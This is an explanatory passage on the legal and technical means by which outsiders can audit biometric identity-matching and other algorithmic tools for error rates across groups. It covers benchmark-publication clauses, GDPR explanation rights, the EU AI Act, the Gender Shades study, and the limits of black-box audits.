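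Some software licences forbid even paying customers to publish benchmark results without the seller's consent. Programmers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose database tests displeased Oracle in the 1980s. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids many terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews, but it gives little help to a county that negotiated its contract.

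Researchers who use test accounts on a live service have some legal protection in the United States. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge found that breaking a website's terms of service to study discrimination was not in itself a crime under the federal hacking law. A company could still close the accounts or sue, and using a forged identity card would break other laws.

Privacy rules restrict the use of samples. California lets a person look at a registered voter's signature to check a match but not copy it, so outsiders cannot run the state's signatures through a rival program. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to biometric data that identify a person. Researchers can often avoid both problems by recruiting volunteers who consent, although volunteers seldom have a reference sample as old as the one in an official file.

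American law gives people rejected by an algorithm few direct rights to information about it, but a lawsuit can force disclosure when the government uses the algorithm. Idaho withheld the formula that set Medicaid budgets for disabled adults, calling it a trade secret. After the adults sued, the court ordered the state to disclose it, and in 2016 a federal judge found that the state's method violated their right to due process. The lawsuit took years, and a protective order can keep documents from everyone outside a case.

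Under the GDPR, people subject to a decision made solely by automated means can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain how it actually used a person's data, and that a court or regulator must weigh any claim of trade secrecy. A rejected bank customer could also request the personal data the bank holds on them, which may include a similarity score. If several hundred customers with a disability did so and pooled the answers, they would have some of the log data that no office publishes. The sample would over-represent people with a grievance, and the right to an explanation weakens if a member of staff really makes the decision.

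The EU's AI Act gives outsiders limited help in measuring these errors. Its list of high-risk biometric systems leaves out software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be. An identity check might still count as high-risk if it is part of a system that decides who gets public benefits. Even then, regulators would get access to the technical files, but independent researchers would not. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data, but only from the largest online platforms and search engines, not from banks or identity companies.

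### How much outputs alone can reveal

Outsiders can learn a great deal about a product by giving it known inputs and recording the results. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) put photographs of 1,270 people through three commercial programs that guess a person's sex, without needing the companies to open their models. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Outsiders can observe false rejections just as easily, because they only need to check whether the tool accepts a genuine sample.

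Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that audits of AI systems miss too much if they test only outputs. Access to a model's internal workings allows stronger attacks and better explanations of failures, while access to documents and training data helps auditors choose what to test. In identity matching, auditors without internal access can still measure how often a tool rejects people with a tremor, but it is much harder for them to find out whether the cause is the training data, the image cleaning or the threshold.

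A vendor's explanations are no substitute for outside measurement. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, showed that a user who receives one explanation from a remote system cannot tell whether it is the real reason. For example, a person told that their selfie was blurred cannot know whether the liveness check actually rejected them because their face didn't move.

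Similarity scores give testers less information than full access to the system but more than a yes-or-no answer, and they are especially valuable for small groups. For example, a tool with a threshold of 40 might accept all 50 volunteers with Parkinson's disease, but with scores that cluster around 43 while other people's cluster around 80. A slightly stricter threshold or a worse photograph would then cause the tool to reject many of them, and the yes-or-no answers alone would not reveal this risk.

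Vendors reasonably object to releasing scores from a live system, because a fraudster who can see the score after each attempt can alter a forgery little by little until it passes. They also worry that competitors will copy their methods, that auditors will mishandle biometric data, and that critics will publish results from unsuitable settings. The security argument is much weaker for error rates by age or disability, which would give a forger almost no help.

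Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards for deeper access. For identity matching, an independent laboratory could test the deployed version of the software on its own samples at the customer's threshold, keep the scores confidential and publish the error rates for each group. An election office or benefits agency could require this test and the right to publish the results in its next contract. It would have to negotiate these terms before signing, while the vendor still wants the sale.
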